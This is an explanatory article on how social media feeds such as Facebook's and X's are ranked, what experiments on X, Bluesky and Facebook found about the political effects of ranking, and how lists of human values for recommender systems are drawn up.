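# Building human values into social media recommender systems: the work in and beyond engineering

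## How a social media feed is ranked and where values enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, usually without a search query. Modern ones grew out of the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which look for patterns across users (people who liked this also liked that). They now choose songs, videos, news articles, products and job adverts, and on social media they build the feed, the column of posts a user sees on opening the app. Few people have time to read everything their friends and followed accounts post, so the order matters a great deal. Most large platforms set it mainly by predicting whether the user will click, like, comment on, share or keep watching each post.

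People also care about things that a click does not record, such as their health, their friendships and an accurate picture of public affairs. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a 2024 synthesis by Stray, Halevy and 20 colleagues, examines how a ranking system might serve those concerns. The team first merged four existing lists: a survey of AI ethics documents, a large user study by the BBC, a collection of well-being measures and an engineering standard for ethical design. They then discussed the merged list with about 40 people at a workshop held at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members are about 100 universities, companies, media organisations and civil society groups. Of the 29 participants who gave their background beforehand, 14 worked in civil society, 8 in industry and 7 in academia. The final list has about thirty values under six themes, ranging from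 usefulness and well-being to safety and the environment.

The synthesis deals mainly with social media, news and entertainment streaming, and mostly leaves aside which posts a platform should delete. Companies publish little about how they build values into their products, so the authors rely heavily on their own experience. Eight of the 22 authors list a technology company as their employer, which gives them knowledge few outsiders have but also a stake in the industry's reputation.

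### From a pool of posts to a feed

Stray and colleagues describe a simplified design that many commercial systems share. It starts with a pool of items, which on social media anyone can add to without prior review, whereas a newspaper's app holds only what the newspaper made. Human and automatic moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough program narrows the pool from possibly billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit that person at that moment. A slower, more careful program then scores these candidates and selects the highest-scoring ones. Many systems finish by comparing the selected items with one another to keep one topic or source from filling the feed.

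Facebook follows this outline closely. According to Meta, its owner, the Feed begins with every recent post from the user's friends, Pages and Groups, minus those flagged as violating its Community Standards. Software makes predictions from thousands of signals about the user, the post and its author, such as how often the user looks at photos or how many members a Group has. It then combines the predictions into what Meta calls a relevance score. After that, Facebook mixes in posts from strangers, and then adverts.

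X, formerly Twitter, does some of these steps in a different order. According to the notes to its published code (X, 2026), its "For You" feed draws candidate posts from two sources. The first is a store of recent posts from accounts the user follows. The second is a program that searches everyone else's posts. It converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. X filters out duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts, scores the rest, and selects the posts with the highest scores. It checks for spam, violence and gore only after this selection. X selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of a later release of the code.

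The final pass for variety is needed because variety depends on the whole list, and scoring posts individually cannot ensure it. X built its model so that candidates cannot influence one another's scores, which lets the company store and reuse scores. But this means ten posts by one prolific author can all score well. X therefore lowers the scores of posts by repeated authors, and Facebook tries not to show several posts from the same Page or Group in a row.

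At every one of these stages, someone has made a judgement about what matters, such as which posts to remove, how to balance friends and strangers, and how much variety is enough. The choice of candidates is easy to overlook. A post that the rough first program misses is never scored, so changing the scoring to favour careful local reporting, for example, will have little effect if such reporting seldom reaches the scoring stage.

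### The ranking formula

Most of the argument about feeds concerns the scoring. In general form the score looks like this:

S(u, i) = Σ wₐ · P(a | u, i) + Σ vₖ · Qₖ(i)

Here u is the user, i is the item (the post), and S(u, i) is the score that sets the post's place in that user's feed. The letter a stands for an action the user might take, such as a like, a reply or a report to the moderators. P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on seeing this post. The weight wₐ sets how much that prediction counts, and it can be negative. The sign Σ means "add up", and the first sum covers all the actions, while the second covers all the quality signals. Each quality signal, Qₖ(i), is a score for the post that is the same for every user, such as a clickbait or toxicity score. Its weight, vₖ, would be negative for toxicity and positive for something like informativeness.

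Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that the core of a real ranking system is typically a weighted sum of this kind, but that the full version often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments for context. Some predictions are amounts instead of probabilities, such as the number of seconds a user will watch. Facebook has more than 100 prediction models, and the influence of each varies with the person and the type of post. X uses a single large neural network, adapted from the Grok-1 language model, to predict 15 actions for every post. The formula in X's notes contains only the first sum, and judgements about spam or violence come in through the filters.

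To illustrate what the weights do with invented numbers, suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a report a weight of −100, and compare two posts.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| An insulting political post | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.38 | −0.02 |

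The insult ranks first with the higher reply weight, and the photo ranks first with the lower one. The predictions are the same in both cases and may be perfectly accurate. A quality signal can also put the photo first. If the reply weight stays at 10 and the insult gets a toxicity score of 0.6 with a weight of −0.3, the insult's total falls from 0.38 to 0.20, below the photo's.

### Engagement, value, well-being and integrity

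Companies, psychologists and regulators use the word "engagement" in different ways, which causes confusion. Here it means what users do with items in normal use, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. Stray and colleagues add that platforms pick out these behaviours because they believe the behaviours correlate with value to the user, the company or somebody else. A survey answer is therefore not engagement, even when a platform predicts the answer and puts the prediction into the same formula as engagement, as Facebook does with the question of whether a post was "worth your time".

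A value is what a person or group considers important in life. This definition comes from value-sensitive design, an approach to engineering in which designers ask whom a technology affects and what those people care about. (Engineers sometimes call the ranking formula itself a "value function", which means only that it returns a number.) Well-being is a broad value that covers how well a person's life is going, including mood, health, relationships and purpose. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of well-being, but they usually measure its subjective side by asking people how far they agree with sentences such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". Integrity, in platform work, means finding and limiting content or conduct that is harmful, deceptive or against the rules, from copyright theft to misinformation. It affects the feed when moderators remove a post and when a low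 score for quality moves a post down.

### Why a weight is a choice of values

A prediction model can estimate how likely a user is to react to a post with an angry face, but people have to decide whether that should raise or lower the post's rank. On Facebook, Meta ranks a post lower if it predicts an angry reaction. Of the six reactions the company lists (love, care, haha, wow, sad and angry), angry is the only one it says has this effect. Someone who defends that decision and someone who objects that anger is sometimes the right response to an injustice would be disagreeing about what a feed is for.

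In Twitter's 2023 formula, a reply carried 27 times the weight of a retweet, and a like carried half the weight of a retweet, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The company had decided to reward conversation, including quarrels. But the ratio does not mean that Twitter valued replies 27 times as much as retweets, because each weight is multiplied by the probability of the action, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms change their weights often, and that Twitter had already updated its published file once.

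Platforms try to use data to find the weights that would bring users back most reliably over the long run. This still involves a choice of values, because somebody has decided that bringing users back is the goal. It also works badly in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method among practitioners. Experiments must be large and long, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights, and estimates from ordinary usage data mix up the effect of the feed with differences between the people using it.

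Newer technology has not removed the difficulty. X reports that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature from its system and that the neural network learns relevance from users' own histories. But the network learns only the probabilities. The weights are still numbers outside it, positive for a like or a share and negative for a block or a report. The code that X released on 20 January 2026, as reported in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, shows outsiders this structure but less about the results. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubts that publishing part of the code will bring clarity, since the Grok model's role in prioritising posts remains unclear.

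### Why values and not only harms

Much public criticism of social media is about harm, and "contributes to depression" sounds more urgent than "keeps users happy". People asked Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) why their synthesis was not simply about harms. In the preprint, they grant that the difference is sometimes only one of wording, since a harm occurs when a system goes against our values. They also point to medical ethics, whose principles have long included respect for autonomy, justice and doing good as well as avoiding harm.

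Their better argument is technical. A ranking system has to put something at the top, and a news recommender barred from promoting false stories still has thousands of true ones to choose from, with no instruction about which the reader should see. A rule against optimising for engagement likewise doesn't specify what to optimise for instead.

Large platforms generally keep predicted engagement as their aim and correct for harms roughly one by one. This has reduced some problems, including clickbait, but it leaves engagement as the default definition of good. The method is also slow and can create new problems. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) give the example of a company that moves from maximising clicks to maximising time in the app, which may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They add that if designers fix the problems they happen to notice,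 the system will reflect the worries and moral views of designers and their friends.

### What a platform maximises

Critics often say that a platform "maximises engagement", and companies often deny it. Both can be right, because a company pursues goals at several levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels.

| Level | How the company uses it | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Overall target for the firm or a large team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
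| Yearly team goal | Compares users who got a team's changes with a holdout, a random group who did not, typically over 6 to 12 months | Change in daily users, views or quality |
| Launch test | Decides whether to release one new feature, typically after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking formula | Orders the posts each time someone opens the app | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

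The levels can conflict. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it had classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months, it had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group. A manager who judged the change on watch time in a two-week launch test would probably have rejected it.

The levels also limit where a given value can go. A toxicity score describes a single post, so it fits into the formula. Life satisfaction describes a person, so although a company can adopt it as a yearly goal and check it against a holdout, the formula needs a proxy for it that can be measured on individual posts, and good proxies are hard to find.

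These distinctions come from a one-day workshop on signals other than engagement. The organisers drafted 20 propositions beforehand from public information and personal experience. Eighteen participants then spent eight hours discussing the propositions, refining them and looking for consensus. They came from seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. The participants sorted the measures that platforms use into six kinds: retention (whether users keep coming back), engagement, quality signals, surveys about a single post, surveys about a user's overall experience, and controls such as "see less like this".

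Eighteen insiders can report what their companies have found, but often without naming the company or showing the data. Cunningham and colleagues therefore list public evidence under most of the propositions, much of it from leaked Facebook documents. Sometimes they know of no clear public evidence, as with several platforms' statement that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. The paper is best read as informed testimony, some of it backed by experiments.

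### Who can answer which question

Stray and colleagues raise the case of a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder. If research indicates that dieting videos make such a person worse, should the feed withhold them from someone who has asked for them? No single profession could settle this question. Engineers can find out how reliable the inference is and how a change would affect the rest of the feed. Psychologists can study whether the videos do harm, and to whom. Lawyers have to say whether a company may infer an illness from someone's viewing at all. Policymakers must decide whether to leave the matter to the company or to impose a duty and have someone inspect the results. If the feed also carries news about diets and drugs, journalists can help judge which stories deserve a wide audience. The paper has two authors from Stanford's psychiatry department, two from the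 Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, and others from the BBC and Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and technologists.

Stray and colleagues propose seven steps for the work inside a company: research the unintended consequences, develop a metric, consider different product designs, implement the change, evaluate it and argue for it with colleagues, set guardrails so that later changes do not undo it, and monitor what the feed shows and what happens to the people who read it. These steps begin after someone has decided which value to favour. Stray and colleagues offer no procedure for making that decision fairly among users, creators, companies and everyone else the feed affects, and they list this as a major open problem.

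## Finding out what the present ranking does to users

Before a platform changes its ranking formula, someone has to find out how the present one affects users. Researchers can't observe the same person in the same month both with and without the algorithm, so they compare two feeds, and the answer depends on which two they choose. X's algorithm raised the share of political posts relative to a chronological feed in 2023, while Facebook's lowered it in 2020.

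Auditors usually measure the effect of a ranking algorithm by comparing its feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The user chose those accounts, so any posts the ranked feed adds or moves up are there because of the algorithm. But a chronological feed is a poor guide to what social media would be like without algorithms. It gives the most space to whoever posts most often. The people posting may also have learned to write what the algorithm rewards, and the user may have followed some of them because the algorithm recommended them. An auditor can instead compare the ranked feed with all the posts on the platform to learn whether it represents them fairly, or ask users whether it gives them what they want.

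Researchers also differ in whether they measure the posts that appear, people's immediate reactions, or their opinions weeks later. There is strong evidence that ranking changes what people see, but the evidence on whether it changes what they think is mixed, and much of the disagreement concerns a few experiments.

### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Each participant then rated their own set of about twenty tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their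 own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the slant, any hostility towards the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

The team reported each difference in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely ratings spread around their average. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading the algorithm's choices, people felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

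The algorithm's tweets left readers a little happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier (0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, since companies test their rankings for whether users come back. Because readers may misjudge an author's mood, the team also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and found the same pattern.

Participants said they wanted the tweets the algorithm chose only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06 SD), and they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked timeline makes people spend more time on the platform. So on politics, what held people's attention differed from what they said they wanted. In a later study of X, the feed was also more likely to amplify posts that did not match the values users had reported, according to Engadget's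 *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Engadget links this to replies, which make up under 7% of interactions but carry far more weight than likes. Because replies are so rare, their weight alone doesn't establish that link.

Milli and colleagues also tested a remedy on the tweets they had collected. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, then built a new timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets. This stated-preference timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than Twitter's. But nearly all the hostility removed had been aimed at the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, while tweets from the other side became rarer. People's feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly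 between the two timelines.

A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore be calmer and also more one-sided. The researchers found a partial fix. Tweets often tied because the score had only three values, and when the researchers broke ties in favour of the less hostile tweet instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and the share of opinions users agreed with did not rise. All of this was exploratory. There may also have been few civil tweets from opponents to promote, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, whereas a platform could search far more.

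The sample was younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a national survey (56% Democrats, compared with 43%). Rating twenty tweets one after another is also unlike scrolling. The main limit is that the study measured feelings just after people read a tweet, and someone who felt worse about Republicans then may not have felt that way a few hours later.

### Three feeds built for Bluesky

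Bluesky, a Twitter-like network, lets outsiders write feed algorithms for its users. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady of Northwestern University and ten colleagues built three Bluesky feeds and randomly assigned participants to them. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who were active on Bluesky took part for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta. Another was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", reduced the prominence of the most prolific and extreme accounts. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

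Engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content most. Northwestern University reports that both rose by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, relative to the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an account from Brady's business school, says people on the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts after the election. The two post-election figures cannot both describe political posts, so the higher one may be for moral outrage alone. Either way, the increase was larger after the election, so an audit a month earlier would have found a smaller one.

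The team could also compare the feeds with Bluesky as a whole, where nearly a quarter of posts contained political language and 6% were toxic. People on the engagement feed overestimated how much members of their own network disliked the other party. They also underestimated how tolerant those members were of toxic posts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Brady suggests that toxic posts attract angry replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval.

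The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or moralised posts, which suggests that a small minority of users supplies most of the signals that push such posts up the feed.

People on the diversified feed saw less outrage and toxicity than those on the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Two descriptions of the diversified feed's algorithm conflict. Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight says it made no decisions about content and only reduced the prominence of the loudest accounts. If the ranking included a toxicity score, the fall in toxic posts shows that the score worked; otherwise, it suggests that the loudest accounts write a disproportionate share of those posts.

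Bluesky's users lean left, and two months is a short time. The researchers also built the engagement feed themselves to imitate commercial systems. It shows what ranking by predicted engagement does, but the commercial systems contain many other terms, including some that push harmful posts down.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Unlike those two studies, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tracked people's political opinions on a real platform's own algorithm, and did so without X's cooperation. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic tab, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs, and paid them to stay on it. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey had spent an average of seven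 weeks on their assigned feed that summer. About 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment took place within both groups, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. In simplified form, they estimated:

Y = α + β₁ · (began chronological × assigned algorithmic) + β₂ · (began algorithmic × assigned chronological) + β₃ · (began algorithmic) + controls + error

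Y is an outcome such as a person's political priorities. Each bracket equals 1 if its description fits the person and 0 otherwise. The number β₁ is the effect of switching the algorithm on, compared with people who began on the chronological feed and stayed there. The number β₂ is the effect of switching it off, compared with people who stayed on the algorithm. The term β₃ accounts for initial differences between the two groups. If switching the algorithm off exactly reversed the effect of switching it on, β₂ would equal −β₁.

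| Outcome (in SD) | Switching on (β₁) | Switching off (β₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11* | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | 0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12* | 0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | 0.12* | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

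An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one had small effects. People who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. A small sample can't explain the null results for switching the algorithm off, because about 3,760 people began on the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one.

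Gauthier and colleagues examined the feeds to find out why the effects were so lopsided. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting, algorithmic and chronological. The average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 27% of the chronological posts but 11% of the algorithmic ones, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal posts.

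The algorithm also changed whom people followed. Among 2,387 participants who shared their account names, those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists (0.18 SD), but not liberal accounts or news outlets. Those who switched it off kept following the same kinds of accounts as before, so their chronological feeds continued to show posts from those accounts. Among people who began without the algorithm, those who switched it on for seven weeks ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched. This estimate comes from a small group, since only 599 people in total ran the extension at the end. Still, it shows a weakness in using the chronological feed as a baseline, because over time the algorithm influences whom people follow and therefore what that feed contains. Milli and colleagues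 had warned that their own comparison could not account for this.

People who seek out a chronological feed may also differ from other users. In this sample, they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still contribute to it. No participant switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the claim that opinions persist after the algorithm is switched off rests on comparing two groups of people.

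The shift to the right came mainly from Republicans and Independents, and other algorithms may not produce the same shift. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever is most engaging, which happened to be conservative content in this setting. In another country it might favour another side. Gauthier and colleagues think the owner's preferences may matter. They also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company.

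### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Three years before the X experiment, a partnership between Meta and outside academics produced the results that people most often cite against the idea that feeds shape politics. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there, which helps explain why companies are reluctant to make a chronological feed the default.

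The chronological feed also changed what users saw. On both platforms, it showed more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. But on Facebook, it also showed less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. After three months, users showed no significant change in affective polarization (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other), issue polarization, or political knowledge.

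The partnership's other experiments had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed. Princeton SPIA (2023) describes another experiment, in which a group drawn from 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. This also had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions.

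### Why the results differ

Neither Guess and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on affective polarization, whichever way people switched feeds. The effects found on X were on opinions about current events, such as a criminal investigation or a foreign war, which are probably easier to change than a lifelong dislike of the other party. Some of the apparent conflict between the experiments therefore comes from the choice of survey questions. There are four main candidate explanations for the rest.

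About half the posts in Gauthier and colleagues' X feeds were political, whereas politics and news made up only a small fraction of what American Facebook users saw from like-minded sources in 2020. A feed that is mostly family photographs gives an algorithm less political material to rank. But switching the algorithm off had no political effect on X either, so a difference between the platforms isn't needed to explain a null result on Facebook. The effect of switching the algorithm on remains unknown for Facebook users.

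When the experiments ran may also matter. The Meta experiments ran through the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when most people had made up their minds and news about the candidates was hard to avoid anywhere. The X experiment ran in a summer without a national election. No experiment has separated the effect of timing from that of platform. But on X, the switches to and from the ranked feed happened during the same weeks, so timing cannot explain the lopsided result there.

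The direction of the switch is a better supported explanation. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to testing a language app by asking its long-standing users to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. This is called hysteresis, meaning that removing a cause does not return a system to its earlier state. The Meta studies all removed something from people who had been exposed to it for years. The X results are what hysteresis would predict, and the accounts that users kept following provide a mechanism.

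Experiments in which people left a platform fit this explanation fairly well, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. According to Gauthier and colleagues, quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Quitting before the 2020 election reduced reported votes for Trump, but this result did not meet the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

The remaining explanation is that moving someone to a chronological feed removes the existing quality signals along with the predictions of engagement. On Facebook, untrustworthy content increased when the algorithm was switched off, which suggests that the algorithm had been limiting it. Uncivil language decreased, as one would expect if engagement ranking had been increasing it. Removing a harmful influence and a protective one together may produce little overall change even if both are strong. The experiment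 therefore tests Facebook's feed as a whole and cannot isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. The Bluesky study comes closer to isolating that effect because the researchers wrote the formula, and there the amplification was large.

Meta also changed Facebook's feed algorithm while the experiment was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made temporary emergency changes after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes systematically reduced misinformation, and Guess and colleagues had not taken them into account. For part of the study, therefore, they were comparing the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* reports that Meta made 63 such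 changes in 2020, and that the public does not know the effects and timing of most of them. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said that the researchers had not discussed the changes widely. Meta said that it had been open about them.

This criticism applies most directly to the findings about untrustworthy content. It weakens the null result on attitudes less, because the emergency changes covered only part of the three months. The direction of the switch and the quality signals have the most evidence of the four explanations, and both could be true. A direct test on Facebook would have to start with people who have never used the ranked feed, or remove the engagement terms from the formula while leaving the quality signals in place.

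### What an auditor may conclude from a null result

A null result is informative when it is precise. Switching X's algorithm off had a reported effect of 0.017 SD on all political opinions combined (P = 0.45), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. Switching it on had an effect of 0.12 SD. An auditor can therefore rule out that seven weeks on the chronological feed reversed a shift of that size. This is a much stronger finding than "no significant effect", which a small and careless experiment could also produce. The auditor should also check that the treatment changed what people saw. It did in the Meta experiments, so their null results cannot be explained by a failure to change the feed.

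But these experiments change the feed for one person at a time while everybody else's stays the same, so someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and passed on. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a nationwide Facebook experiment in which a message about voting produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Comparing individuals alone would have missed most of the effect. One remedy is to assign whole clusters of friends to the same feed, which platforms have long done when testing their own products, but the Meta studies assigned individuals.

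Some outcomes are visible only across the whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement (2026)* describes a simulation of a switch to a chronological feed. The simulated debate consistently became less segregated into separate camps, a collective effect that an experiment on individuals could miss. The results also seem to depend on timing, since the chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months. The simulation is weak evidence for the size of the collective effect because it has to assume whose posts people would have seen. It treats anyone who retweeted a political leader in the previous month as that leader's follower.

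Authors also respond to incentives. If politicians and publishers write angrier posts because the algorithm ranks such posts higher, people on chronological feeds will see them too, and a comparison between feeds will miss the change. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that the Meta experiments largely do not address this criticism, perhaps the strongest one against engagement ranking.

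Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect most of these problems to push estimates towards zero. They acknowledge that experiments can also overestimate effects, and that the estimates can't easily be corrected afterwards. Their argument limits what a null result can rule out, but it doesn't make a null result evidence of harm. They also think such experiments are well suited to helping someone decide whether to take a break from social media, because everyone else would keep using it, just as in the experiment.

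An auditor of Facebook and Instagram could report that moving consenting American adults to a chronological feed in late 2020 did not detectably change their polarization or political knowledge within three months. To report that the algorithm has no political effect, the auditor would need experiments that include people new to the algorithm and change the feed for whole groups of friends, plus a dated record of every change the company made to the ranking during them.

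## Choosing the values and deciding who chooses them

An audit can show that a feed contains more anger or fewer news outlets than some alternative, but whether that is a fault depends on what the feed ought to do. Someone has to list the values at stake and decide which should give way when they clash. Who does this matters because their decisions affect everyone who uses the feed and some people who don't.

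### Drawing up a list

Stray and colleagues began with their four existing lists and added a set of virtues for technological societies, the feminist ethic of care, and African philosophical traditions that emphasise the bonds among people. They also added a few items by hand to cover familiar worries about recommenders, such as polarization. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI then completed a survey in which each chose a type of recommender, such as a social network or a news aggregator, and rated how important every value on the draft list was for it. Small groups then discussed the values at the workshop, and Stray and colleagues revised the list and its definitions.

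The main difficulty was finding a level of detail between "do good", which is too general to guide anyone, and a particular metric, which is too narrow to count as a value. The final table therefore gives each value an interpretation for recommenders, an example indicator, and an example design that would promote it. For control, one indicator is whether users agree that they feel in control of their news feed.

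A list made this way depends on who took part. Civic engagement, environmental sustainability, and tradition and history did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms, but Stray and colleagues kept them and noted that their importance varies between cultures. Forty people from religious organisations might well have considered tradition highly relevant. The table also doesn't rank the values, so a company can use it to check for omissions but not to set priorities.

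Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, took merging further. They combined the Stray list with five others, three from the social sciences and two from studies of the social networks Reddit and Weibo, for a total of 145 values. They wanted values that software could detect in a single post, so they removed "control over your recommender", which describes a platform, and "diversity of content", which describes a whole feed. They also removed values that depend too much on the individual reader, which left 111. A language model then labelled posts from the feeds of 100 X users, and the team merged any two values whose labels correlated at 0.6 or more. The final library has 78 values.

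This procedure is quick and repeatable, but it can merge two different ideas because they often appear in the same posts. It also discards values about how a platform treats its users, because no post can express them. A company that wants a list for its ranking formula would need a separate list for the rest of the product.

The length of a list also affects which values people choose from it. Kolluri and colleagues had 257 Americans re-rank their own X feeds with a browser extension, using either all 78 values or only those from one of the six source lists. Participants could give each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The average weight on "equality" was 0.50 among people who had only its source list, and 0.07 among people with the full library. The researchers suggest that the second group had moved to more specific values, such as "broadminded" or "care, compassion,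 empathy", so the 0.07 does not show that they were indifferent to equality.

### Starting from a psychological theory

The alternative to merging lists is to start from a theory of what motivates people. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values in 1992, and Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided them into 19 in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. The values are arranged in a circle, with values that share a motivation next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

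| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, pleasure | Conservation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, equality and justice, protecting nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

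i2Insights' *Understanding values* (2022) describes conservation as an emphasis on order and resistance to change, self-enhancement as the pursuit of one's own success, and self-transcendence as concern for the welfare of others. A few values span more than one category, such as pleasure, which belongs partly to self-enhancement.

A designer can see from the circle, but not from a merged list, that a feed that promotes tradition will probably have less room for independent thought, so it makes sense to ask users about the two together. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, chose the theory for this reason. They also wanted a set of values that was small enough to fit on a settings page and that psychologists had tested in many populations.

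But Schwartz's theory describes what motivates people, so its 19 values leave out much of what they expect from a platform, including accuracy and privacy. An invented story about a sick child can express caring as strongly as a true one, so a feed ranked only by these values could fill up with moving but false stories. The theory is better suited to asking users what they would like to see, while the Stray list is better suited to checking what else the platform owes them.

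### Three conflicts

The circle covers conflicts between motivations, but many of the hardest cases involve conflicts between people. Free expression can conflict with safety, for example, because some users will feel threatened if everyone may post anything. Showing a post to fewer people is milder than deleting it, but Stray and colleagues count undue limits on distribution as a restriction of expression too.

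In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 100 are threats. A classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the harmless posts, so the feed demotes 90 threats and 198 harmless posts. Engineers can report these figures and adjust the threshold, but they can't say how many wrongly demoted posts are acceptable for each threat caught. The errors may also affect the people the rule should protect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which members of minorities repeated racist language to call it out, and platforms mistook their posts for hate speech. But threats can frighten people into silence, so a safety rule sometimes protects expression. Whatever the threshold, telling people when their posts are demoted and letting them appeal would make mistakes easier to correct.

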